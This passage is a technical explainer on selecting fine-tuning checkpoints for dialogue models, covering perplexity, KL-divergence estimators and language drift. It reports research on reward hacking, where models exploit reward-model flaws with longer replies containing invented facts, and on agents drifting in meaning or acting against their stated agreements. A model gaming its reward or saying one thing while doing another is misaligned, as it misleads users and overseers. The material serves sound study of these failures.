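# Choosing when to stop fine-tuning a dialogue model: likelihood drift, task reward and fair comparison

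## Fine-tuning a dialogue model for reward, and the checkpoint that has to be chosen

A dialogue model is a language model that writes replies in a conversation, for instance as a customer-service assistant, a negotiating agent or a general chatbot. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, then fine-tune it by further adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) for a narrower purpose. Often that purpose is to increase a reward, a number that scores each reply or finished conversation. Training for reward takes hundreds or thousands of small updates, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Usually only one checkpoint goes into a product or a table of results, so the developers have to choose which one to use.

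The decision matters because checkpoints from a single run differ in quality. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 completed runs, most of them on mathematics, and reports a median accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. The models in those runs learned to imitate worked answers, without a reward. Training for reward tends to be less steady. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes runs in which one checkpoint does well on new tasks and another, saved only a few steps away, does poorly.

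### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a system, called a policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, apply this to dialogue. The state is the conversation so far plus whatever part of the reply the model has already written. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries. The model gives every token a probability, picks one, appends it and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The model receives a reward only then, for the reply as a whole.

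The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product of token probabilities. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens in a conversation $x$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose a negotiating partner asks which items the model would like, and the reply is "I want hats", counted as three tokens. The model gives "I" a probability of 1/2, then "want" 1/4, then "hats" 1/8. The product is 1/64. Products of this kind become unmanageably small for longer replies, so researchers take logarithms and add. The log-likelihood of the reply is ln(1/2) + ln(1/4) + ln(1/8), or about −4.16.

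Perplexity turns this sum into a per-token figure that does not grow with length:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

In the example, the average log-likelihood is −4.16/3, about −1.39, and the perplexity is exactly 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If later training cuts the probability of "hats" from 1/8 to 1/64, the perplexity of the same reply doubles to 8. Lower perplexity always means higher average log-likelihood, so ranking checkpoints by either gives the same order, as Chang and colleagues point out. The formula applies to any text, including text the model did not write, and papers differ in whose text they score and with which model.

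### Where the reward comes from

The simplest reward is the outcome of a task. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents talk to each other to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10, and its reward was the total value of the items it got. Agents that failed to reach a deal scored zero.

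Most conversations have no such score, so Sodhi and colleagues used similarity to a human agent's reply instead. They compared the meaning of the two replies with an automatic metric called BERTScore and set the reward to 1 if the similarity passed 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The model can word its reply differently from the human, but one human's reply still counts as the right answer.

A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of several replies people will prefer. To train one for OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked contract labellers to rank four to nine replies to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They fitted the network so that the difference between two replies' scores gave the log odds of a person preferring one to the other. In cross-validation, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences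 of labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those of other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

Developers can also skip the fitting and have an existing language model grade replies. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) used an OLMo model to score replies from 0 to 5. The reward rose by only about half a point during training, because the model's scores rarely covered the whole scale. Scores that vary so little make it hard to tell checkpoints apart.

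These are all proxy rewards, meaning that training maximises a score that stands in for what people want from the dialogue. Even the negotiation score, which measures its task exactly, does not reward intelligible English.

### What each training method does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a dialogue model on replies that people have written, without using a reward. At each position in a reply, the update raises the probability of the token the person used, given everything before it. Researchers usually treat the resulting model as the original model and measure how far later training moves from it.

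Online reinforcement learning has the model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make tokens from better-scoring replies more likely and tokens from worse-scoring replies less likely. Replies count as better or worse relative to a baseline, which in proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reward predicted by a second network, called the critic or value model. PPO also limits each round of updates. Under the clipped objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This movement is measured from the model just before that round, so small changes over many rounds can add up to a large departure from the original model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, removes the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical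 Report* (2024) is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed collection of replies and their rewards. Sodhi and colleagues built theirs from one human reply and five model replies for each conversation, and tried three methods. The first applies the supervised update only to replies with high rewards, which raises the probability of good replies but does not directly lower the probability of bad ones. The second, the decision transformer, puts a token for the reward in front of each reply during training, then uses the token for the highest reward when generating replies. The third, a form of Q-learning, trains small extra output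 layers to estimate the value of each possible next token, and uses those estimates to reweight the original model's probabilities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model or newly generated replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that each update pushes up the likelihood of the preferred reply and pushes down that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The loss depends on the gap between the two likelihoods, each measured relative to the original model. It can therefore improve while both likelihoods fall, provided the rejected reply's falls faster.

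### One run from start to finish

The negotiation experiment shows how such training can affect both reward and likelihood. Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. The snapshot with the best perplexity on validation dialogues, which were set aside for choosing between snapshots, became the original model. Two copies of it then negotiated with each other in 4,086 simulated conversations, and only one copy learned. When the researchers had let both learn, the pair drifted away from human language. After every four reward updates, they made one supervised update to keep the learner's language close to human writing.

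The learner's average score against the original model reached 7.1 out of 10, compared with about 5.4 when the original model played against itself. Its perplexity on human validation dialogues rose from 5.62 to 6.03, meaning that it assigned slightly lower probability to human wording. Lewis and colleagues gave two possible explanations: the model might be writing worse English, or it might simply be saying different things in a negotiation.

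Those figures cover only the start and end of the run. Choosing a checkpoint requires knowing what happens in between, which an invented run can illustrate.

| Updates | Mean reward | Perplexity on unseen human dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 12.3 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 13.0 |
| 600 | 0.56 | 14.6 |
| 800 | 0.61 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 24.5 |

Someone who tolerates a perplexity up to 20% above the original model's, which is 14.4, would keep the checkpoint at 400 updates, while someone who wants the highest reward would keep the one at 800. The final checkpoint, at 1,000 updates, has lower reward and higher perplexity than the previous checkpoint.

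The training loss is not enough to choose a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for users of the company's reinforcement-learning library, warns that the loss may fluctuate while the model is improving. It recommends watching the mean reward and the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved.

### Penalty, stopping rule and selection rule

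A developer concerned about the right-hand column of that table can address it in three places, which descriptions of training do not always distinguish.

A penalty sits inside the training objective and affects every update. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), the model maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

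where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\rho$ the original model and $\beta$ a number that sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was under the original model loses about 0.23 of its reward. This discourages drift without fixing its size. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to steer towards a chosen distance.

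A stopping rule determines when the updates end. Often it is a fixed amount of training. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, trained for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. The rule can also be a limit on drift, in which case training ends when the model reaches the limit and there are no later checkpoints to include in the table.

A selection rule chooses among existing checkpoints and changes no weights. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used such a rule but called it early stopping, although training had already finished. Every chatbot trained for 2,000 epochs, or passes over the data, on an objective that contained a KL term. The researchers then chatted with each bot at three candidate epochs to compare them, and kept epochs 1,600 and 1,800 for the two best bots.

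A limit can also be used to select a checkpoint. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) rewarded models for giving bad advice, scored every checkpoint, and in most of these runs reported the last one whose share of incoherent answers stayed under a threshold, 5% in the strict version and 15% in the loose one. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) combined several criteria. It grouped checkpoints by their KL divergence from the supervised model, took the one or two with the highest validation reward in each group, and read 10 to 20 sample outputs before choosing one.

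Most of these procedures build on one of two rules. Drift-based stopping ends training, or discards all later checkpoints, once a measure of change from the original model passes a set limit. Reward-based selection keeps the checkpoint with the highest measured reward.

Even before reinforcement learning begins, the checkpoint with the best likelihood may not be the one with the best reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that their supervised models overfit on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. They trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model by the reward model's score. Sodhi and colleagues instead picked the epoch with the best validation loss, both for the supervised model and for the models they fine-tuned for reward.

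Anyone comparing training methods has to choose a checkpoint for each, because each method produces a series of checkpoints and a results table has room for one entry per method. Keeping the last checkpoint is also a choice. Higher reward alone does not settle the comparison, and Rafailov and colleagues note that slightly more reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily desirable. The choice of checkpoint matters most when methods earn similar rewards. On one customer-service dataset, Sodhi and colleagues recorded average rewards for PPO of 0.272, 0.268 and 0.274 after one, three and five epochs, against 0.276 for the supervised model and 0.314 for the decision transformer. PPO falls short of the decision transformer at all three epochs, but differences of this size between checkpoints could reverse the order of two methods whose rewards are a few thousandths apart.

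## Measuring how far a model has drifted: three quantities that papers call perplexity or divergence

Lewis and colleagues calculated their negotiating model's perplexity on human dialogue. Other researchers calculate what they call perplexity on the model's own replies, and others report a KL divergence instead. These quantities differ in whose text is scored and which model scores it. One can fall while another rises during a single run.

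| Measure | Who writes the text | Which model scores it | Value before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People | The fine-tuned model | The original model's perplexity on human dialogue |
| Response perplexity | The fine-tuned model | The original model, or another fixed model | The scoring model's perplexity on the original model's replies |
| KL divergence | The fine-tuned model | Both the fine-tuned and the original model | 0 |

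### Definitions

Let $h(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $y$ in conversation $x$, and let $\pi$ and $\rho$ be the corresponding probabilities for the fine-tuned and original models. Researchers can sample from $h$ by collecting human dialogue, but they cannot calculate it.

Held-out perplexity takes human replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$, containing $N$ tokens in all, and scores them with the fine-tuned model:

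$$\text{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}(\pi) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi(y_i \mid x_i)\right), \qquad y_i \sim h.$$

For response perplexity, the fine-tuned model writes the replies and a fixed model, here the original one, scores them:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{response}}(\pi) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \rho(y_i \mid x_i)\right), \qquad y_i \sim \pi.$$

KL divergence scores the fine-tuned model's replies with both models and averages the log-ratio:

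$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Its value depends on the order of the two models. $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$, which papers on reinforcement learning call the reverse KL, averages over what the fine-tuned model writes. The forward KL, $\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the original model writes. If fine-tuning makes a reply that the original model used often extremely rare, the forward KL becomes large, while the reverse KL is barely affected.

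### Held-out perplexity measures distance from people

The score of any human reply splits into two parts:

$$-\ln \pi(y \mid x) = -\ln h(y \mid x) + \ln \frac{h(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Average both sides over human replies and divide by the average number of tokens in a reply. The left side becomes the log of held-out perplexity. On the right, the first part becomes the entropy of human dialogue, $H(h)$, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model of how people talk. The other part becomes a KL divergence from the human distribution. So, per token,

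$$\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}(\pi) = H(h) + \text{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi).$$

The same holds for the original model. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the human entropy, which nobody knows:

$$\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}(\pi) - \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}(\rho) = \text{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi) - \text{KL}(h \,\|\, \rho).$$

Reward training raised the negotiating model's perplexity on the validation dialogues from 5.62 to 6.03. Since ln(6.03/5.62) is about 0.07, the model moved about 0.07 nats per token further from human negotiators, judging by those dialogues.

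Neither term on the right compares the fine-tuned model with the original one. A model can change a great deal without changing its held-out perplexity if it ends up as far from human dialogue as it started. It can also change in ways that barely affect the probability it gives to human text. Suppose a fine-tuned model replies exactly as before half of the time, and otherwise produces one fixed string of nonsense. Every human reply keeps at least half of its former probability, so its log-likelihood falls by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over a reply of 20 tokens, that raises held-out perplexity by no more than 3.5%. A developer who tolerates a 20% rise would keep this model, even though anyone chatting with it would notice the problem within a few turns.

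### Response perplexity mixes drift with entropy

The fine-tuned model's own replies allow a similar split:

$$-\ln \rho(y \mid x) = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} - \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

Averaged over those replies, the left side is the cross-entropy under the original model, which is the log of response perplexity. The right side is the KL divergence plus the fine-tuned model's own entropy, again per token:

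$$\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{response}}(\pi) = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) + H(\pi).$$

Response perplexity therefore rises with drift only if any fall in entropy is smaller than the increase in drift. Reward training often lowers entropy because the model concentrates on replies that score well. The numbers in this invented example are in nats per token, except perplexity.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
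|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's replies | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Cross-entropy under the original model | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Response perplexity | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 1.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models are the same, so the cross-entropy equals the entropy and the perplexity is $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2. Afterwards, the model uses a narrow set of replies, each fairly ordinary by the original model's standards, so response perplexity drops to $e^{2.0}$, or 7.4. The KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, rises from 0 to 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 nats per token, or 24 nats over a 20-token reply. A rule that stops training when perplexity rises would never trigger here, even for a model as degenerate as one negotiator that came to use only five utterances. Recording the entropy alongside the perplexity would reveal the problem with little extra compute,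 since the model already calculates its token probabilities as it generates text.

Response perplexity does rise when a model's language becomes stranger or more varied. In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a bot to identify a secret image by asking questions. They measured the perplexity of its questions under a separate language model trained on human questions about images. On the simplest version of the game, a bot that had only learned to imitate people scored 2.62, while a conventional bot fine-tuned for success at guessing scored 10.62. The fine-tuned bot scored 40.66 with nine images to choose from and nine rounds of questions. But Cogswell and colleagues caution that a lower score is not always better, because the language may have drifted towards it, or the new task may call for different questions.

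The choice of scorer also changes what response perplexity measures. If another fixed model $q$ replaces $\rho$, the log of response perplexity equals $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + H(\pi)$. The KL term, which measures distance from $q$, was already above zero before fine-tuning and can shrink as the model moves away from its starting point.

### Length, sampling and units

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) expresses the KL divergence of a whole reply as the expected sum of the divergences at each token. At 1.2 nats per token, the divergence is 24 nats for a 20-token reply and 240 nats for a 200-token reply. A limit per reply is therefore stricter for models that write longer replies, while a limit per token does not stop replies from getting longer.

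Small per-token figures can also be falsely reassuring. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) bounds how much the similarity between a model's two responses to the same prompt can differ from one model to another. The bound is the square root of the whole-response KL. The largest possible difference is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once that KL reaches one nat. A 20-token reply reaches one nat at 0.05 nats per token, and a 200-token reply at 0.005.

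Sampling settings affect the measured divergence because a deployed model rarely draws tokens from its raw probabilities. Developers may lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, or allow only the most likely tokens to appear. Suppose that at some point the fine-tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the original model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is 0.19 nats. At temperature zero the fine-tuned model always writes "yes", and its divergence from the original model's raw distribution rises to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaging the log-ratio of the raw probabilities over that output gives ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats, which matches neither divergence.

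According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimator it describes is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about sampling from a truncated set of tokens and scoring with the full distribution. Truncating both sides causes a different problem, since one model may give zero probability to a token that the other produced, which makes the estimated KL infinite. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) measured how much such mismatches contributed to the estimated distance between two inference engines, the programs that run a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, they contributed 0.73 of a distance of 0.86 when the five most likely tokens were kept, and 0.06 of 0.45 when 100 were kept.

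Comparing models that divide text into different tokens requires another unit, because a token in one vocabulary may cover more text than a token in another. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses bits per byte of text. If a token averages four bytes, 1.2 nats per token is about 0.43 bits per byte.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

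An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible reply, so researchers estimate it from sampled replies. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes the estimators that most training libraries still use. Each starts from the ratio $r = \rho(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$ for a reply sampled from $\pi$. The plain estimator, $k_1 = -\ln r$, is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it is noisy, since individual values are often negative although the true divergence cannot be. Halving the square of $\ln r$ gives $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$, which is never negative but is biased. Adding $r - 1$ to the plain estimator gives $k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$, which is never negative and stays unbiased because the average of $r - 1$ is zero.

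Schulman compared them on two bell curves of equal width, where the true KL divergence is easy to calculate. Bias and standard deviation for a single sample appear below as multiples of the true value.

| Estimator | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
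| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Reducing the standard error to 10% of a true divergence of 0.005 takes about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. On this evidence, $k_3$ looks like the obvious choice.

When a language model has drifted a long way, $k_3$ can be much noisier than $k_1$. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the original model on 512 prompts. With one sampled review per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Most of the problem came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned one almost never did. When one turned up, $r$ was enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical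 instability in calculating that ratio. They applied $k_3$ to whole reviews, whereas training code commonly applies it token by token, where ratios are usually less extreme. Still, reward training is meant to make some of the original model's replies rare, and $k_3$ is least reliable when that happens.

Their own estimator samples replies in the usual way, but at each position it calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. (Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization.) The estimator is unbiased, cannot be negative, and never has higher variance than $k_1$. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, roughly what $k_1$ would give with twice as many samples.

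The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, and storing all these probabilities takes a lot of memory in large training runs. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares versions that store probabilities for a few extra sampled tokens, for only the most likely tokens, or for only the token actually used. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest. This estimate is unbiased and less noisy than one from sampling alone.

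A good estimate of KL divergence can still work badly as a penalty. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of a given reply and the replies that the model tends to produce, but software that differentiates the estimate accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos show that for $k_1$ the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. In a small simulation they ran, the divergence went up. Differentiating $k_3$ does pull the model back, but towards a different optimum from the one the developer specified.

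In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the variants by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made training unstable, and subtracting $k_3$ from the reward made it collapse. Training stayed stable with $k_3$ in the loss, the arrangement that GRPO made popular, although its gradient is biased. Only subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and they found that unbiased gradients produced models that performed better on both mathematics and new subjects. The same penalty strength $\beta$ can therefore restrain models quite differently in two papers, so measured KL divergence is a safer basis for comparison.

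Noise in the estimator can affect which method appears to offer the better trade-off between reward and drift. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with $k_1$ and 18 with their own, less noisy estimator, using a range of penalty strengths. They plotted the reward–drift frontier, the highest reward reached at each level of drift. Models trained with their estimator made up 76% of the points on the frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats.

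### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

All three measures are calculated from probabilities of text, but a sentence can be probable English without meaning what it should. Researchers call it language drift when a model trained for a task departs from the way people use words. This is hard to study in open conversation because nobody knows exactly what each message is meant to convey. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which the intended meaning is known.

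One agent reads a French image caption and sends an English message to another agent, which translates the message into German. The French-reading agent's reward is the log-probability that its partner assigns to the correct German caption. This reward does not require the message to be good English. Both agents had already learned to translate by training on a collection of talks. Lee and colleagues had human English captions for the same images but used them only for evaluation. They scored the English messages and the German translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

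In some runs, the reward included a term for the message's log-likelihood under a separate English language model. In others, it included both that term and one for how well the message matched the image, as scored by a model that pairs captions with pictures. The ranges below cover four language models trained on different text.

| Reward for the French-reading agent | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the German translation |
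|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Task only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and likelihood | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Task, likelihood and image match | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Training for the task alone improved the German by 8 points and worsened the English by 15. Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to its German BLEU on development data, which is close to reward-based selection, so these results don't come from letting a run go on too long.

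The likelihood term recovered most of the lost English BLEU, largely by improving grammar. With the task reward alone, the agent produced 57% of the determiners (words such as "the") found in the human translations of a development set. Adding the likelihood term raised this share to 72%, but the share barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). For a caption describing an old man in a black jacket, the agent with the likelihood term wrote a nearly grammatical sentence about an old man in a jacket but left out the colour. Adding the image term as well raised the shares to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

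Ranking the agents by likelihood would have put the wrong one first. Messages from the agent trained without the image term were slightly more probable under a fixed language model than messages from the agent trained with it, but they were further from the human English. In a particularly clear case of changed meaning, one agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Its partner had learned the new meaning too, so the German was still correct and the reward did not penalize the change.

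The agent also had no incentive to end its message and tended to repeat the same token, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French caption. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, ran the same game with a different training algorithm and measured the effect of such a cap. Task training lowered the English message's BLEU score by 10.2 points without the cap and by 6.0 points with it.

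Lu and colleagues also distinguish structural drift, where the model loses grammar, from semantic drift, where words change meaning, and functional drift, where the agent's actions no longer match its words. For example, a negotiator might agree to one deal and carry out another, and scoring its text would not detect this. They measured structural drift by the likelihood of the English, and semantic drift by whether an image-matching model could find the right picture among 20. Their proposed training method periodically has a copy of the model imitate a version briefly trained for the task. It improved likelihood by 11% but did not change the image score. A developer tracking only likelihood would have seen the language improve and missed that its meaning was no easier to recover.

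### Language drift under verifiable rewards

Modern reasoning models learn largely from verifiable rewards, which depend only on whether a final answer passes an automatic check. The reasoning before the answer is not rewarded directly, much like the English message in the translation game. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) defines language drift as $\text{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over prompts, where $h$ is the human distribution over reasoning and answers together. Held-out perplexity tracks the same kind of divergence.

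Sullivan and Koller prove that training with verifiable rewards puts no upper limit on this divergence. Their proof mixes the original model with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning available and then gives the right answer. As the original model's share of the mixture shrinks, reward never falls and the divergence grows without bound. For supervised fine-tuning, they prove that a finite limit exists, because the loss is a log-perplexity on a fixed set of examples, and a model cannot keep that low while giving those examples vanishing probability. Both results concern what the objective permits, so a particular supervised run may still drift further than a particular reward-trained one, as they acknowledge.

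Their most striking theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the expected reward. This result depends heavily on the direction of the divergence. The best possible policy always gives the right answer, so it gives zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write. $\text{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi)$ is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to something people might write, so a model that wrote perfectly clear English and never made a mistake would count as having drifted infinitely far. The divergence that developers usually monitor, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$, can stay finite for such a model. If the original model answers a question correctly one time in fifty, a model that keeps only those correct replies, in their original proportions, has moved ln 50, or 3.9 nats for the whole reply. The theorem does not establish that higher reward requires less readable reasoning,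 or how much drift a useful gain in reward would need.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using both verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning with five random seeds each. They had no way to calculate a divergence from human language, so they measured legibility by cutting each piece of reasoning off at ten points and having three other small language models predict its final answer without seeing the question.

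Sullivan and Koller found that the Llama model's reasoning was less legible after reward training than after supervised training, by 0.24 on their summary measure. The gap was 0.17 for Gemma and practically zero for Qwen (0.02 in the other direction). The supervised Llama and Gemma models were also more accurate, which might have made their reasoning easier to follow. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with supervised checkpoints whose accuracy matched the reward-trained ones, and the gaps widened slightly, to 0.28 for Llama and 0.18 for Gemma.

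The proposed explanation for the difference between the models is how much each had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers and had to find new ways of working, which would have changed how they wrote as well. Separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than separate supervised runs were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The explanation is plausible but rests on three small models and one dataset, and the readers who judged legibility were language models with no more than about a billion parameters.

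## Stopping when the likelihood drifts: the rule, its variants and its failures

For drift-based stopping, the developer picks a drift measure and a limit before training starts. In its basic form, the rule ignores task reward.

### The procedure

Let $d_0$ be the value of the drift measure for the original model.

1. Fix the original model and the scoring text. Held-out perplexity needs human dialogues that training has not used. Response perplexity and KL divergence need a fixed set of prompts for every checkpoint to answer, with the same sampling settings each time.
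2. Measure $d_0$.
3. Set the limit, either as an absolute value or as a multiple of $d_0$. KL divergence starts at zero, so it needs an absolute limit.
4. Decide whether a large fall also counts as drift, and if so set a lower limit too.
5. Set the patience $k$, the number of consecutive measurements outside the limit that will end training.
6. Train for a fixed number of updates, save a checkpoint and measure it. Repeat until $k$ measurements in a row fall outside the limit or the planned training ends.
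7. Return the last checkpoint inside the limit.

In the invented run from the first section, held-out perplexity started at 12.0 and was then 12.3, 13.0, 14.6, 17.9 and 24.5 at intervals of 200 updates. A limit of 1.2 times the starting value is 14.4. Training ends at 600 updates with a patience of one and at 800 with a patience of two, and the rule returns the checkpoint at 400 in both cases. The extra patience would have helped if the reading of 14.6 had been noise and the next had been 14.0, because training would then have continued.

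The limit of 1.2 lets the model move 0.18 nats per token (ln 1.2) further from human dialogue than the original model was. An absolute limit of 20 would have selected the checkpoint at 800 updates instead.

The lower limit in step 4 matters most for measures taken on the model's own replies. As the previous section showed, response perplexity can fall while KL divergence rises, so a rule with only an upper limit can miss a model that now repeats a few stock phrases.

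### Why developers watch drift

A reward model learns from a limited range of text, usually replies that resemble the original model's. Ziegler and colleagues penalised drift partly to keep the fine-tuned model within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In their experiments on writing style, they also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only style.

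Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, showed that the reward can look normal when training goes wrong. They trained a Chinese assistant with 7 billion parameters using a plain version of PPO. The reward rose and the training loss stabilised, as in a successful run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the assistant's replies with the original model's, higher reward did not mean better replies. The assistant had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. The reward model already had a weakness of this kind. In the test cases where its rankings differed most from people's, it gave higher scores to noticeably longer replies, some of which contained invented facts.

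Three other measurements did change markedly as reward and human judgement diverged: the KL divergence from the original model, the average length of replies, and perplexity. Replies became longer and perplexity fell, so a developer waiting for perplexity to rise would not have seen a signal to stop. Zheng and colleagues describe this perplexity as the fine-tuned model's uncertainty about its own replies, which makes it closer to a measure of entropy than to either perplexity in the previous section.

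Zheng and colleagues recommend these measurements for catching serious failures. They found it hard to tell which of two similar models was better, so the measurements are less useful for ranking checkpoints. A tight limit on changes in length and perplexity would have stopped every version of PPO they tried, including the stable ones, because all of them showed similar changes early in training.

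In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert likewise says that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. But he also shows a healthy run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on verifiable rewards for about a million episodes without a KL penalty. Its reward climbed while its KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so a given amount of drift is less worrying when an automatic check supplies the reward.

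### Combining likelihood and reward

The strictest variant keeps the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on validation dialogues. It suits supervised training, where perplexity usually falls before it rises. In reward training, perplexity may rise from the first update, in which case the rule selects the original model.

A more permissive variant keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose perplexity is at most some value $a$:

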